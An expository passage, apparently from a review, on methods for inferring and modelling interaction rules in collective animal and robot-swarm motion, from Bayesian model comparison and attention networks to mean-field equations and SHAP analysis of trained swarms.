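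Simulations suggest why a topological rule might be useful to starlings, though they don't show that starlings use it. When Ballerini and colleagues simulated a predator's attack, flocks with a metric rule most often broke into five pieces, while flocks with a topological rule most often stayed whole. Kumar and De (2021), in *Flocking*, also found topological interaction more effective at producing order in unbounded space.

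The number six or seven is less certain than the finding that the range depends on neighbour rank. A bird's position relative to its sixth neighbour could reflect a chain of responses through the birds between them, so the pattern might extend beyond the neighbours that any one bird responds to. But a chain of responses to nearest neighbours would cover the same number of birds at any density, so it would still count against a range fixed in metres.

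### Comparing candidate rules

Another approach is to write down several possible rules and compare how well each one predicts the recorded movements. Bayesian comparison does this by calculating how probable those movements would be under each rule.

Suppose an animal in a ring-shaped tank can reverse direction at each of four time steps. It meets an oncoming neighbour at the third and fourth steps, and reverses only at the fourth. Under one rule, the animal ignores neighbours and reverses with probability 0.25 at every step, so the record has a probability of 0.75³ × 0.25, or 0.11. Under another, social rule, it reverses with probability 0.05 when alone and 0.5 when it meets a neighbour. The record then has a probability of 0.95² × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.23, so it favours the social rule by about two to one.

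This comparison is unfair if the researcher chose 0.5 after seeing the data. The Bayesian approach averages over all the values that seemed possible beforehand:

$$P(\text{data}\mid\text{rule})=\int P(\text{data}\mid\theta,\text{rule})\,P(\theta\mid\text{rule})\,d\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the rule's adjustable settings. The result is called the marginal likelihood. If 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 had seemed equally plausible for the social rule, the average would be 0.13 and its advantage would almost disappear. A flexible rule therefore has to predict the data better to make up for its flexibility.

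Mann, Perna and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-scale Inference of Interaction Rules in Animal Groups Using Bayesian Model Selection*, used this method on glass prawns in a ring-shaped tank. They compared eleven rules for when a prawn reverses direction, using films of six prawns. Some of the results were:

| Rule | Log marginal likelihood (bits) |
|---|---|
| No interaction | −69,036 |
| Nearby prawns, current positions only (best version) | −59,102 |
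| Five nearest neighbours | −58,114 |
| All prawns equally, at any distance | −57,976 |
| Nearby prawns, with memory of recent encounters (best version) | −57,963 |

A difference of one bit doubles the odds. Adding memory to the rule for nearby prawns improved it by more than 1,100 bits. The researchers tried memory because they noticed that one prawn would often turn round only after passing another, when a rule based on current positions would no longer account for the encounter.

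The rule with memory scored only 13 bits higher than the rule in which every prawn affects every other. That still means odds of about 8,000 to one in favour of the rule with memory, but only if one of the listed rules is right. If all of them leave something out, a small error repeated over thousands of frames could account for the difference.

Mann and colleagues also required a rule to reproduce the group's behaviour. They simulated each rule with the settings inferred from individual movements, then compared the number of prawns that ended up going clockwise in the simulations and in the real experiments. The rule with memory passed this test, while the best rule based on nearby prawns' current positions failed. The test is stricter than fitting a rule directly to the group pattern. Sumpter, Mann and Perna (2012), in *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour*, report that several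 different rules could reproduce the prawns' group pattern with suitable settings.

Social behaviour can also look quite different at the group and individual levels. *A model comparison reveals dynamic social information drives the movements* found that the distribution of humbug damselfish suggested only weak social behaviour, yet individuals had a strong tendency to follow one another's movements. Simulations showed that the two findings were compatible.

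The group's behaviour during filming also affects which parts of the rules researchers can recover. Mann (2011), in *Bayesian Inference for Identifying Interaction Rules in Moving Animal Groups*, tested the method on simulated animals whose rules he knew. When the animals were circling in a mill, he could reliably estimate the strength of attraction and alignment, but not the distance over which they interacted.

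### Learning the rule with a neural network

Bayesian comparison can only choose among rules that someone has thought of. A neural network can learn a rule without a list of candidates, but the result may be hard to interpret. Heras, Romero-Ferrero and colleagues (2019), in *Deep attention networks reveal the rules of collective motion in zebrafish*, tried to avoid this problem by splitting the network into two smaller functions that they could plot.

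They filmed groups of 60, 80 and 100 young zebrafish and trained networks to predict whether a fish would have turned left or right one second later. The inputs were the fish's own movement and the positions and velocities of its 25 nearest neighbours. One function, $\Pi$, gives each neighbour's influence on the turn, with positive values favouring right. The other, $W$, gives that neighbour's weight. The network combines them as a weighted average and converts the result into $p$, the probability of a right turn:

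$$z=\frac{\sum_i W_i\,\Pi_i}{\sum_i W_i},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

For example, if there are two neighbours, one with an influence of +2 and a weight of 3 and the other with an influence of −1 and a weight of 1, then $z$ is (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25 and the probability of a right turn is 0.78. A network that uses learned weights like these is called an attention network.

For turns between 20 and 160 degrees, the attention network predicted the direction correctly about 85 per cent of the time. A less readable network did only slightly better, at 85.6 per cent. A model that used only the fish's own movement reached 60 per cent.

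Plots of the influence function $\Pi$ show that the rule changes with speed. Slow-moving fish were attracted to, repelled by or aligned with a neighbour, depending on where it was. At high speeds, fish mostly aligned with their neighbours, but were also repelled at close range. The weights show that a fish typically took account of 8 to 22 neighbours, of which 1 to 10 mattered more than the rest. Nearby neighbours and those on a collision course were given more weight.

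Each function takes only a few inputs, six in the case of $\Pi$, so researchers can hold most of them fixed and plot the effect of the others. This is easier than interpreting 150 inputs at once, but it still produces many plots instead of a short rule. When Heras and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents, it recovered the rule the agents followed and the number of neighbours they responded to.

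As a control, the researchers trained the same network with shuffled neighbour trajectories. Its accuracy fell to 70 per cent, which they take as evidence that the original network had mostly learned real interactions. But the network reached only 60 per cent without any neighbours, so something other than real interactions must have helped the predictions in the shuffled data. The tank walls are a plausible cause. In both the real and the shuffled data, a fish oddly seemed to turn the opposite way to neighbours behind it, and the researchers attribute this to the walls.

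### From a learned function to a formula

Symbolic regression can turn a learned function into an equation. It is often combined with a graph network, which applies the same small neural network to every pair of neighbouring agents, adds up the results, and uses the total to predict how each agent will move. The less readable zebrafish network had this form. To obtain a formula, a researcher records the small network's outputs for many inputs. A program then searches combinations of simple operations, such as addition, multiplication and powers, for a short expression that gives nearly the same outputs.

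The researcher first has to restrict the pair network's output. In the zebrafish study, the network produced 128 numbers for each neighbour, and there is no reason to expect any one of them to correspond to attraction or repulsion. If the agents move on a flat surface, limiting the output to two numbers makes them easier to interpret as a push or pull in some direction.

This method turns trajectories into a formula, which is easier to read than a set of plots but may still be wrong. Suppose the learned repulsion is 1 at a distance of 1, 0.5 at a distance of 2 and 0.25 at a distance of 4. The formula $1/d$ fits exactly, but so does an exponential curve that levels off at 0.21. At a distance of 8, $1/d$ gives 0.125 and the exponential gives 0.21. A search weighted towards short formulas will return $1/d$, but only observations at other distances can show which formula is right.

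Other researchers fit stochastic differential equations, which include randomness. *An examination of force maps targeted at orientation interactions in moving groups* describes work that began with a single fish in a tank. The researchers modelled its turning as random but persistent, with an extra term for avoiding the wall. They then added social responses and fitted the equation to pairs and groups of five.

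The same approach can start from the whole group. Dyson, Yates and colleagues (2014), in *Onset of collective motion in locusts is captured by a minimal model*, used recordings of locusts marching round a ring. They described the group by one number, $z$, the share going clockwise minus the share going anticlockwise. From the recordings they estimated how $z$ tends to change at each value (the drift) and how much it fluctuates (the diffusion). They looked for individual behaviour that would produce both.

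In their model, a locust may reverse on its own at rate $r_1$, after meeting one locust going the other way at rate $r_2$, or after meeting two at rate $r_3$. For a group of $N$ locusts, this gives

$$\text{drift}=-2r_1z+\tfrac12 r_3z(1-z^2),\qquad
\text{diffusion}=\frac{2}{N}\left[r_1+\tfrac14(2r_2+r_3)(1-z^2)\right].$$

The rate $r_2$ does not appear in the drift, because when two locusts meet, each is equally likely to turn. Only encounters with two others push the group towards the majority direction, so Dyson and colleagues conclude that locusts must effectively respond to at least two neighbours at once to keep a large group marching together.

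Each rate in the equations has a plain meaning, but the data determine some rates better than others. When the researchers fitted the equations to each group size separately, $r_2$ ranged from 0 to 0.19 with no steady trend. This rate affects only the fluctuations, and only in combination with $r_3$, so its fitted value is hard to treat as a fixed property of a locust.

### When positions look like responses

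Researchers using any of these methods can mistake where animals tend to be for how they react. One reason is that neighbours influence each other at the same time. For example, a leader may ignore its follower and swim in a circle to the left. The follower cuts the corner and ends up on the leader's left. In a response map, the leader appears to turn towards its neighbour, although only the follower is responding.

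The problem can arise even if neither animal responds to the other. In *A note on the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions*, Perna, Gregoire and Mann (2014) simulated two particles moving along the same preset path, five metres apart. Each particle deviated randomly from its assigned position, and neither responded to the other. The researchers then analysed the tracks as if animals had made them.

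When one particle travelled behind the other, the maps showed attraction beyond five metres and repulsion at closer range, both through changes in speed. When the particles travelled side by side, they appeared to avoid each other by turning. These patterns resemble those in the maps for fish, which usually swim one behind the other, and for pigeons, which usually fly side by side.

This happens because random displacements tend to be followed by a return to normal. If a particle that is normally five metres behind its neighbour randomly moves two metres forward, the gap shrinks to three metres. On average the particle then drops back, which looks like repulsion. If it randomly drifts backwards instead, on average it then catches up, which looks like attraction. Tracking errors have the same effect, even if the animals never change their relative positions.

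The simulations also produced false evidence of other interactions. The particle in front appeared to lead because it reached each bend in the path first. With three particles, the apparent response to two neighbours was stronger than the average of the separate responses, so a departure from averaging does not prove that three animals are interacting. When displacements lasted longer, the particles also appeared to align.

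The fish could still have been responding to each other, since real animals have to respond to something to stay together. Perna and colleagues accept that interaction rules shape a group's arrangement. But a fish that only tries to stay behind its neighbour could produce the same map as one with separate rules for attraction and repulsion. A later study of mosquitofish, *Identifying differences in the rules of interaction between individuals* (2016), acknowledges this possibility.

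Some researchers use the link between positions and responses deliberately. *Body size affects the strength of social interactions and spatial organization* inferred interactions in a schooling fish from positions alone, using a method from physics that treats commonly occupied distances as if forces held the fish there. It found that larger fish attracted each other more strongly. These inferred forces describe the spacing compactly, but because they are derived from the spacing, they cannot independently show what caused it.

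Several corrections help, though none removes the problem. Herbert-Read and colleagues modelled the influence of the walls and of the animal's past movements, but this does not account for influences they failed to measure. Smoothing the tracks reduces random errors but makes the remaining errors last longer, which can look like alignment. Perna and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the size of tracking errors and how long they persist.

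Researchers can also simulate animals that keep the observed spacing without reacting to each other, add realistic errors, and compare the resulting map with the real one. Shuffling the neighbours' tracks, as in the zebrafish study, is less useful here because it removes both the spacing and any interaction, so a drop in accuracy could come from losing either.

Perna and colleagues suggest looking at what happens when an animal leaves its usual position, especially in groups whose members have reasons to go in different directions. Romero-Ferrero, Heras and colleagues (2023), in *A study of transfer of information in animal collectives*, created such a situation by training some zebrafish to expect food near a light. When the light came on, the trained fish swam towards it, and the researchers modelled how the untrained fish followed. The untrained fish gave more weight to neighbours in front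 of them, especially fast-moving ones.

Training some fish to respond to a light gives them a reason to move that the others lack. If the untrained fish then move too, this is better evidence that they are responding to their neighbours than film of an undisturbed shoal. But once the untrained fish start moving, they also influence one another. Virtual reality experiments, such as those on locusts, avoid this problem by letting the researcher control every neighbour the animal sees.

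## Deriving group behaviour from the local rules

Researchers can simulate a candidate rule to see what a group following it would do. Each simulation covers only one group size and one choice of settings, so it can take many runs to learn which settings matter. For some rules, researchers can learn this directly from an equation for the whole group.

Deriving such an equation usually takes two simplifications. Coarse-graining means tracking a few group-level numbers instead of the state of every agent. A hundred agents that can each go left or right have about 10³⁰ possible arrangements, but only 101 possible counts of how many go right. The mean-field approximation treats every agent as responding to the average of the whole group instead of to its particular neighbours. Without this approximation, the next step would depend on who was next to whom as well as on how many were going right.

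### From individual switches to a group equation

In one model, each of $N$ agents is going left or right. Each agent turns round spontaneously at rate $s$, and at rate $c$ it copies the direction of another agent chosen at random. A rate of 0.01 means once in 100 units of time on average. Researchers have applied this model to ants choosing between two food sources and to traders in financial markets. *Deriving mesoscopic models of collective behaviour for finite populations* (Jhawar, Morris and Guttal, 2018) works through it in full.

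Let $m$ be the share of agents going right minus the share going left. It is 1 if everyone goes right, −1 if everyone goes left and 0 if the group is evenly split. The group's polarisation is the absolute value $|m|$.

Suppose seven of ten agents are going right and three left, so that $m$ is 0.4, and let $s$ be 0.01 and $c$ be 1. Each left-going agent has a 7/9 chance of picking a right-going agent from the nine others, so copying causes 3 × 7/9 = 2.33 switches to the right per unit of time. Each right-going agent has a 3/9 chance of picking a left-going one, so copying also causes 7 × 3/9 = 2.33 switches to the left. Copying doesn't favour the majority because, although each member of the minority is more likely to copy someone going the other way, there are fewer of them.

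Spontaneous turns, by contrast, reduce $m$. Per unit of time, the seven right-going agents make on average 0.07 turns to the left, and the three left-going agents make 0.03 turns to the right. Each turn changes $m$ by 0.2, so on average $m$ falls by 0.2 × (0.07 − 0.03) = 0.008.

For a large group in which a share $x$ goes right, the two kinds of switch occur at these rates:

$$\text{to the right: } N(1-x)(s+cx),\qquad \text{to the left: } Nx\,[s+c(1-x)] .$$

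Each switch changes $m$ by $2/N$, so the average change in $m$ is the difference between the two rates multiplied by $2/N$. The copying terms cancel, leaving $-2sm$.

The switches still come at random times, so $m$ fluctuates around this average change. The variance it gains per unit of time is the total rate of switching multiplied by $(2/N)^2$. Since $x(1-x)$ equals $(1-m^2)/4$, the result is

$$dm=-2sm\,dt+\sqrt{\frac{4s+2c(1-m^2)}{N}}\;dW ,$$

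where $dW$ is a random shock with an average of zero and a variance of $dt$.

The drift, $-2sm$, comes from spontaneous turns, which shrink any majority because it has more members to lose. The $4s$ under the square root is the noise from those same turns, and $2c(1-m^2)$ is the noise from copying. Copying noise is strongest when the group is evenly split and disappears when everyone agrees, because copying then changes nothing. Both noise terms are divided by $N$ because a single switch matters less in a large group.

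This equation treats many small jumps as continuous motion. Jhawar and colleagues justify this in two ways. Van Kampen's method takes the equation for how the probability of each group state changes over time, expands it in powers of $1/N$, and keeps the two largest terms. Gillespie's method assigns a rate to each kind of switch and approximates the number of switches in a short interval with a normal distribution whose mean and variance are equal. Both methods give the same equation for this rule. The equation's predictions agree with simulations of the individual agents, apart from slight differences in small groups.

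### Order that comes from noise

In an infinitely large group the noise vanishes, and $m$ decays to zero. The average equation therefore predicts an even split. In a finite group, the long-run probability of each value of $m$ is

$$P(m)\propto\left(1-m^2+\frac{2s}{c}\right)^{\frac{Ns}{c}-1} .$$

If $N$ is larger than $c/s$, the exponent is positive and an even split is the most likely state. If $N$ is smaller than $c/s$, the exponent is negative and the most likely states have everyone going the same way. With $s$ at 0.01 and $c$ at 1, the threshold is 100 agents.

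Noise produces this order because it is weakest where the agents agree. Without spontaneous turns, copying would move $m$ up and down at random until it reached 1 or −1, where it would stay because no agent would be left to copy a different direction from. On average, copying reduces the disagreement $1-m^2$ at a rate of $2c/N$, while spontaneous turns reduce a majority at a rate of $2s$. The two rates are equal when $N$ is $c/s$. In smaller groups, agreement builds up by chance faster than spontaneous turns can undo it, though a small group still occasionally swings from nearly all left to nearly all right.

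### A rule that favours the majority

Under a different rule, used in place of copying, each agent picks two others at random at rate $k$ and switches direction if both are going the other way. In the group of ten, three agents go left and seven go right. A left-going agent has a 7/9 × 6/8 = 0.58 chance of picking two that go right, while a right-going agent has a 3/9 × 2/8 = 0.08 chance of picking two that go left. Multiplying each chance by the number of agents going that way shows that the majority gains, on average, three members through this rule for every one it loses.

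For a large group, the drift becomes

$$-2sm+\frac{k}{2}\,m(1-m^2) .$$

If $k$ is more than $4s$ and the group is close to evenly split, the new term pushes $m$ away from zero faster than spontaneous turns pull it back. The two effects balance at $m=\pm\sqrt{1-4s/k}$. If $s$ is 0.01 and $k$ is 0.1, this gives $m=\pm 0.77$, so about 89 per cent of the agents go the same way. Dyson and colleagues fitted a drift of the same form to data on marching locusts.

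Here the order comes from the drift, and noise only disturbs it. The table shows the typical size of $m$ (its root mean square) for different group sizes, using the settings from the examples. The last column is for agents that ignore one another.

| Group size | Copy one agent | Switch if two disagree | No interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.03 |

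Someone who studied only groups of ten would see considerable order under either rule and might attribute it to the wrong one. The difference would be clear in groups of a thousand.

### Copying in schools of fish

Jhawar, Morris and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-Induced Schooling of Fish*, used this effect of group size to study how *Etroplus suratensis*, a small cichlid, aligns with its companions. They filmed groups of 15, 30 and 60 young fish in a shallow round tank 1.8 metres across, for about three and a half hours per group size, and calculated the average heading arrow at each moment. In groups of 60, the arrow's length was most often close to zero, meaning the fish had no common direction, while in groups of 15 it was most often close to 1. Groups of 30 showed both tendencies.

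In the smallest groups, nearly all the fish often swam the same way. Chance alone does not explain this, since 15 fish with random headings would have a polarisation of only about 0.23.

The researchers then estimated the drift from how the arrow changed over intervals of about six seconds, and the noise from the size of its random fluctuations. At every group size, the drift was a weak pull towards disorder. The noise was strongest when the fish were disordered, and weaker in larger groups. The fitted equation has the same form as the one for copying agents, with 0.05 in place of $s$ and 2 in place of $c$. The formula for $P(m)$ also applies to headings on a flat surface, so these values give a limit of 40 fish, between the groups of 30 and 60. This figure is rough because the simulation of copying fish that best matched the recorded polarisation had a ratio of 20.

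The pull towards disorder was equally strong at every group size, which suggests that the fish followed much the same rule throughout, and that the effect of size didn't come from fish behaving differently when crowded. The walls don't seem to explain the result either. When Jhawar and colleagues discarded every frame in which a fish was within 15 centimetres of the wall, the fitted equation barely changed, even though this removed up to 80 per cent of the data for one group size.

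To test other rules, they simulated fish that responded to up to four others at a time, as well as a version of the Vicsek model in which every fish is a neighbour of every other. Both models fitted the data best when fish mainly aligned with one other fish at a time. When simulated fish responded strongly to two others at once, large groups stayed ordered, unlike the real ones. A weak response to two others would hardly change the group's behaviour, so the data cannot rule it out.

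*Etroplus* therefore seems to differ from locusts, which must respond to at least two neighbours to keep a large group marching together. The experiment doesn't show how a fish chooses which fish to follow. In the model, a fish copies a random member of the group, however far away, but a real fish may well follow one of its neighbours.

A later analysis of the same recordings, *Discovering mesoscopic descriptions of collective movement with neural stochastic modelling*, used neural networks to estimate the drift and the noise without assuming a formula for either. Like the original analysis, it found that the drift pulled groups towards disorder and that the noise was strongest in disordered groups. This suggests that the original result did not depend on the choice of formulas, though it doesn't show that other fish would behave the same way. In simulated groups of 30 agents, the networks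 also distinguished copying from a rule involving three agents, although the groups' polarisation looked similar under both.

### Predicting the behaviour of robot swarms

Roboticists usually know the local rule because they wrote it, and they want to predict what the swarm will do without running every possible experiment. Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg recommend rate equations for this in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*. The designer lists the states of one robot's control program, such as searching and avoiding a collision, and works out how often a robot switches between them. The equations then give the average number of robots in each state over time.

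Suppose a searching robot meets any particular other robot once every 100 seconds on average, then spends an average of five seconds getting out of the way. In a swarm of $N$ robots, the number searching, $N_s$, changes as

$$\frac{dN_s}{dt}=-0.01\,(N-1)\,N_s+\frac{N-N_s}{5} .$$

The average number of searching robots, $N_s$, stops changing when $N_s=N/[1+0.05(N-1)]$, where $N$ is the size of the swarm. In a swarm of ten, an average of 6.9 robots are searching. In a swarm of a hundred, only 16.8 are, and the average stays below 20 however large the swarm is. A designer can use the equation to judge when adding robots is no longer worthwhile.

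Lerman and colleagues report that Martinoli and Easton's equations agreed quantitatively with simulations of 16 to 24 robots. In models of how ants divide up tasks, the average equations agreed with exact random models for as few as ten ants. However, groups of this size are not always large enough for average equations to be accurate. The rate equation for copying agents contains only the drift, so it predicts an even split at any group size, yet ten copying agents with the settings used above nearly all go the same way. Copying creates the strong correlations between agents that, according to Lerman and colleagues, large departures from the average require. They consider such departures unlikely if the agents are fairly independent.

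A Fokker–Planck equation keeps the noise by describing how the probability of every possible state changes over time. The formula for $P(m)$ is the long-run solution of such an equation. Hamann uses the same kind of equation for robots' positions in his work on space-time continuous models. One equation describes the partly random path of a single robot, and the corresponding Fokker–Planck equation gives the expected density of robots at each place and time. The density can show where a swarm will gather, which a count of robots in each state cannot.

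Goswami and Hamann (2014), in *Investigation of A Collective Decision Making System of Different Neighbourhood-Size*, measured the drift directly by simulating 101 agents choosing between two options, ignoring the agents' positions in space. At each step, the program drew a random sample of five or seven agents, and one of them changed its opinion. For each possible split of the sample, a rule determined whether the change favoured the sample's majority or its minority.

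They tried all eight symmetric sets of rules for samples of seven. The swarm moves towards unanimity when every split favours the majority, and returns to an even division when every split favours the minority. If only splits of six to one favour the majority, the outcome depends on the starting point. A swarm that is already nearly unanimous moves towards unanimity, while one that is nearly even moves towards an even division.

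Goswami and Hamann also calculated the drift from the rules. They worked out the probability of each possible sample, as for balls drawn from an urn without replacement, and added these probabilities together, counting each as positive or negative according to the rule for that sample. They report that theory and simulation match, but they judged this from plots and did not test robots. They focus on the drift because it predicts a swarm's long-term behaviour. That is reasonable for rules that favour the majority, but it would be misleading for a small group of copying agents, whose drift points towards disorder even though the group is seldom disordered.

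Another approach avoids an equation for the group. PageRank, Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages, scores a page by how likely someone who follows links at random is to reach it. In *The PageRank algorithm as a method to optimize swarm behavior*, Coppola, Guo and colleagues replace the pages with the local states of a single robot, such as how many neighbours it has, and the links with the possible transitions between those states. The designer marks some states as desirable, and a search program adjusts the robot's policy so that the robot is more likely to reach them.

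For example, suppose a robot on its own finds company with probability 0.3 at each step, and a robot in company leaves with probability 0.1. In the long run, each robot spends 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent, of its time in company. Halving the probability of leaving raises this to 86 per cent. But if every robot stays longer, fewer robots move about, and those that do will find the others in clusters. The probability of finding company may then no longer be 0.3, and the designer would have to estimate it again for the new policy.

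Coppola (2021), in *Automatic Design of Verifiable Robot Swarms*, explains that evaluating a policy in this way is faster than simulating the swarm because it takes much less computation, which grows only with the number of local states. He applied the method to consensus, pattern formation and gathering. Because the scores describe one robot, he later added a neural network that estimates the whole swarm's performance from what its robots observe.

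PageRank scores can also help explain a policy after a computer has found it. *A model-based framework for learning transparent swarm behaviors* (2021) compares the scores before and after optimisation to see which local states the policy makes more likely. In one task, the optimised robots relied mostly on changes in their surroundings, rather than their own movements, to improve their situation, particularly when they already had neighbours. This comparison helps a designer explain the robots' behaviour, but it doesn't predict how long the swarm will take to finish the task or how much its performance will vary.

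### When averaging fails

The average equation for copying agents is simple because any agent can meet any other and an agent's chance of switching is proportional to the share of the group going the other way. In many real groups, at least one of these assumptions is false.

If agents respond to only a few neighbours, the group average can be a poor substitute for what they perceive. Suppose 60 per cent of a large group is going right. An agent that joins the majority of the whole group is certain to go right, but one that joins the majority of three randomly chosen agents does so with probability only 0.65. A researcher can correct for this by averaging over all possible samples, as Goswami and Hamann did, so long as the samples are random.

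The neighbours an agent copies are not a random sample of the group if agents going the same way are clustered together. Suppose 100 agents form a ring, with one block of 50 going left and the other 50 going right, and each agent copies a randomly chosen immediate neighbour once per unit of time on average. Only the four agents at the edges of the blocks can change direction, and each has an even chance of picking a neighbour from the other block. The group therefore makes an average of two switches per unit of time. The mean-field approximation predicts 50, because it assumes that half of the agents an individual might copy are going the other way.

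The fish experiment ran into this problem with its largest groups. Jhawar and colleagues also filmed schools of 120 and 240 fish, which were even less ordered than the smaller ones. But these schools often spread across much of the tank, and fish in one part sometimes swam in a different direction from the school as a whole. A single average heading no longer described what each fish was responding to, so the researchers left these groups out of their main analysis.

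Strongly curved responses cause errors even when there is no clustering. Cazenille, Bredeche and Halloy (2016), in *Automated optimisation of multi-level models of collective behaviour in a mixed society*, use an equation for cockroaches choosing between two shelters. The more cockroaches there are in a shelter, the less likely each one is to leave it. For the American cockroach, the rate of leaving is

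$$\frac{0.44}{1+4193\,(x/S)^2}\ \text{per second},$$

where $x$ is the number of cockroaches in the shelter and $S$ is the number it can hold. In a shelter for 50 with five cockroaches inside, the rate is 0.010. If the shelter instead holds one cockroach half the time and nine the other half, the average number is still five, but the average of the two rates is 0.084, about eight times as high. Fluctuations matter much less if the response is close to a straight line, or if the number of neighbours hardly varies. Language-model agents, whose response to a majority can follow an S-shaped curve, raise the same difficulty.

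In the cockroach study, the researchers worked from the group to the individual. They started with an equation that others had checked against experiments. It predicts that the cockroaches divide evenly between the shelters when each has room for less than about 80 per cent of the group, and gather in one shelter when each has more room. A search program then adjusted two models of individual cockroaches to reproduce this behaviour. One of the models has 45 adjustable settings, so many different combinations of settings might reproduce it equally well.

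The standard rate equation also fails when agents have memory, because it assumes that what an agent does next depends only on its present state. It would treat a robot that always waits exactly ten seconds as if it could leave at any moment, with an average wait of ten seconds. If 20 robots start waiting together, the equation predicts that they leave gradually, when they actually all leave at once. Adding states can often fix this, for instance by dividing the wait into ten stages of about a second each, but the number of equations grows with the amount an agent has to remember.

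The timing of updates can matter even for agents without memory. Lerman and colleagues warn that agents updating all at once can behave very differently from agents updating one by one. Suppose 60 of 100 agents are going right and each one wants to join the smaller side. If they decide one at a time, the group soon settles close to an even split. If they all decide at once, all 100 go left, and at the next step they all go right.

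## Explaining swarms whose behaviour was learned by training

A trained agent's local rule is a neural network, and its designers wrote only the reward. Researchers can query the rule as often as they like, but they can't read it as they would read Vicsek's. If the reward includes a bonus for staying near others, flocking is unsurprising. Li, Li and Zhao (2023) left out any such bonus in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*.

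In the simulation, a predator gains 1 point for every step in which it touches a prey, and the prey loses 1. Caught prey stay in the simulation. Agents also lose a small amount of reward for accelerating and a larger amount for turning. A prey's reward does not depend directly on where other prey are or which way they face.

Each agent senses its own position, velocity and heading, and the relative positions and headings of up to six prey and six predators, listed from nearest to farthest. It controls its forward acceleration and its turning rate. All the prey share one policy, and the predators share another. Li and colleagues trained ten prey and three predators together for 2,000 episodes of 100 steps, in a square whose opposite edges join.

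The prey learned to flock. Li and colleagues measured how well each prey's heading matched its nearest neighbour's, on a scale where random headings score 0.64 and identical headings score 1. The average rose from 0.65 to 0.82 over training, and to about 0.96 once flocks had formed within an episode. The prey also moved slightly closer together. The average distance to the nearest neighbour fell from 22 to 19 per cent of the largest possible distance, compared with about 23 per cent for ten prey scattered at random. In a walled square, prey that lost a further 0.1 points for touching a wall began to swirl in a circle.

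### Why the reward is not an explanation

Many different policies can earn the same reward. Prey could also avoid predators by scattering, for example. The same reward also produced different results in different settings. When agents could perceive others only within a third of the square's largest distance, alignment reached just 0.75. When Li and colleagues trained prey without predators, the prey didn't flock at all. This shows that predators matter during training, but not how a prey responds to what it perceives. For that, Li and colleagues offer only the hypothesis that predators squeeze the prey into the remaining space and so line them up.

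In *Micro-Swarm Locomotion Optimization in Dynamic Flow using Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Berman and Gal (2026) trained 16 simulated micro-robots to move upstream through a pulsing flow. The robots learned to arrange themselves in ways that reduced the peak flow, and to advance whenever the flow reversed, although neither behaviour was part of the reward. Berman and Gal identified these behaviours from the robots' trajectories and measured how far the swarm spread out in each phase. Those measurements describe the pattern more precisely, but they don't connect it to what each robot senses.

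Li and colleagues tested whether their prey were flocking or merely fleeing in the same direction by removing the predators after training. The prey stayed aligned, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of flocking. But each prey's observation uses zeros for missing agents, and a relative position of zero also means a predator exactly where the prey is. During training, the prey could always perceive all three predators, so removing them gave every prey the same unfamiliar input. Because each prey also senses its own compass heading, they could all have turned in the same preferred direction without responding to one another. Running trained prey one at a time would test this. If each chose the same heading when alone, the alignment would not be evidence of flocking.

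### From observation to action

In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) try to fill in the missing steps for predators and prey trained with the same reward. They first examine which observations affect a prey's action, then how those actions produce the group's behaviour.

To score the observations they use SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. When researchers apply it to a network, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains, the inputs take the place of the players and the prediction takes the place of the winnings. What a player adds can depend on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order of joining:

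$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs without $j$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are known.

Suppose a prey's turning rate is 0 when neither input is known, 0.3 when only the predator's position is known, 0.1 when only a neighbour's position is known, and 0.5 when both are known. The predator's position adds 0.3 if it is revealed first and 0.4 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The neighbour's position adds 0.1 if it is revealed first and 0.2 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The two values add up to the full output of 0.5.

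A network needs a value for every input, so the usual way to leave one out is to fill the gap with values from other recorded observations and average the results. Mi and colleagues used observations of 50 prey over 500 time steps and filled the gaps from 100 random observations. The nearest predator's relative position had the strongest effect on turning. Acceleration depended only weakly on anything the prey observed.

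Filling gaps in this way can create situations that no agent has ever been in. For example, a prey's nearest predator may be 0.2 away and its second nearest 0.5 away. If a borrowed value puts the "nearest" predator at 0.9, the list is no longer in order, but the network's response still counts towards the score. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that methods of this kind routinely use combinations of inputs that never arise in practice. The alternative is to borrow only values that are plausible given the other inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the model or the data. Here the aim is to explain the model, so the unrealistic inputs are defensible, but they make small differences between scores hard to trust. Mi and colleagues also found that the east–west and north–south parts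 of a position received different scores, although neither direction is special in the simulation. They suggest that the training data gave the policy a directional bias.

### What retraining can show

To check whether the inputs mattered, Mi and colleagues trained new policies with some inputs masked and tested them on 20 random seeds. The prey still aligned and grouped without their neighbours' orientations, but coordination disappeared without relative positions. Mi and colleagues conclude that relative position is critical for coordination and orientation is not.

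However, retraining without an input produces a new policy, whose behaviour does not show how the original policy used that input. Suppose the original prey matched their neighbours' headings, but fleeing from the same predators would have aligned them anyway. Prey retrained without those headings would still align, even though the original policy used them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed testing attribution scores by removing inputs and retraining, but acknowledges that the retrained model is not the one that produced the scores. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that findings from the retrained model may not hold for the original.

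*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes some versions of Shapley values that require training a new model for every subset of inputs and others that only require querying a single fixed model. Mi and colleagues' SHAP scores describe one fixed policy, but their masking experiments describe newly trained ones, so the experiments confirm the scores less strongly than they appear to.

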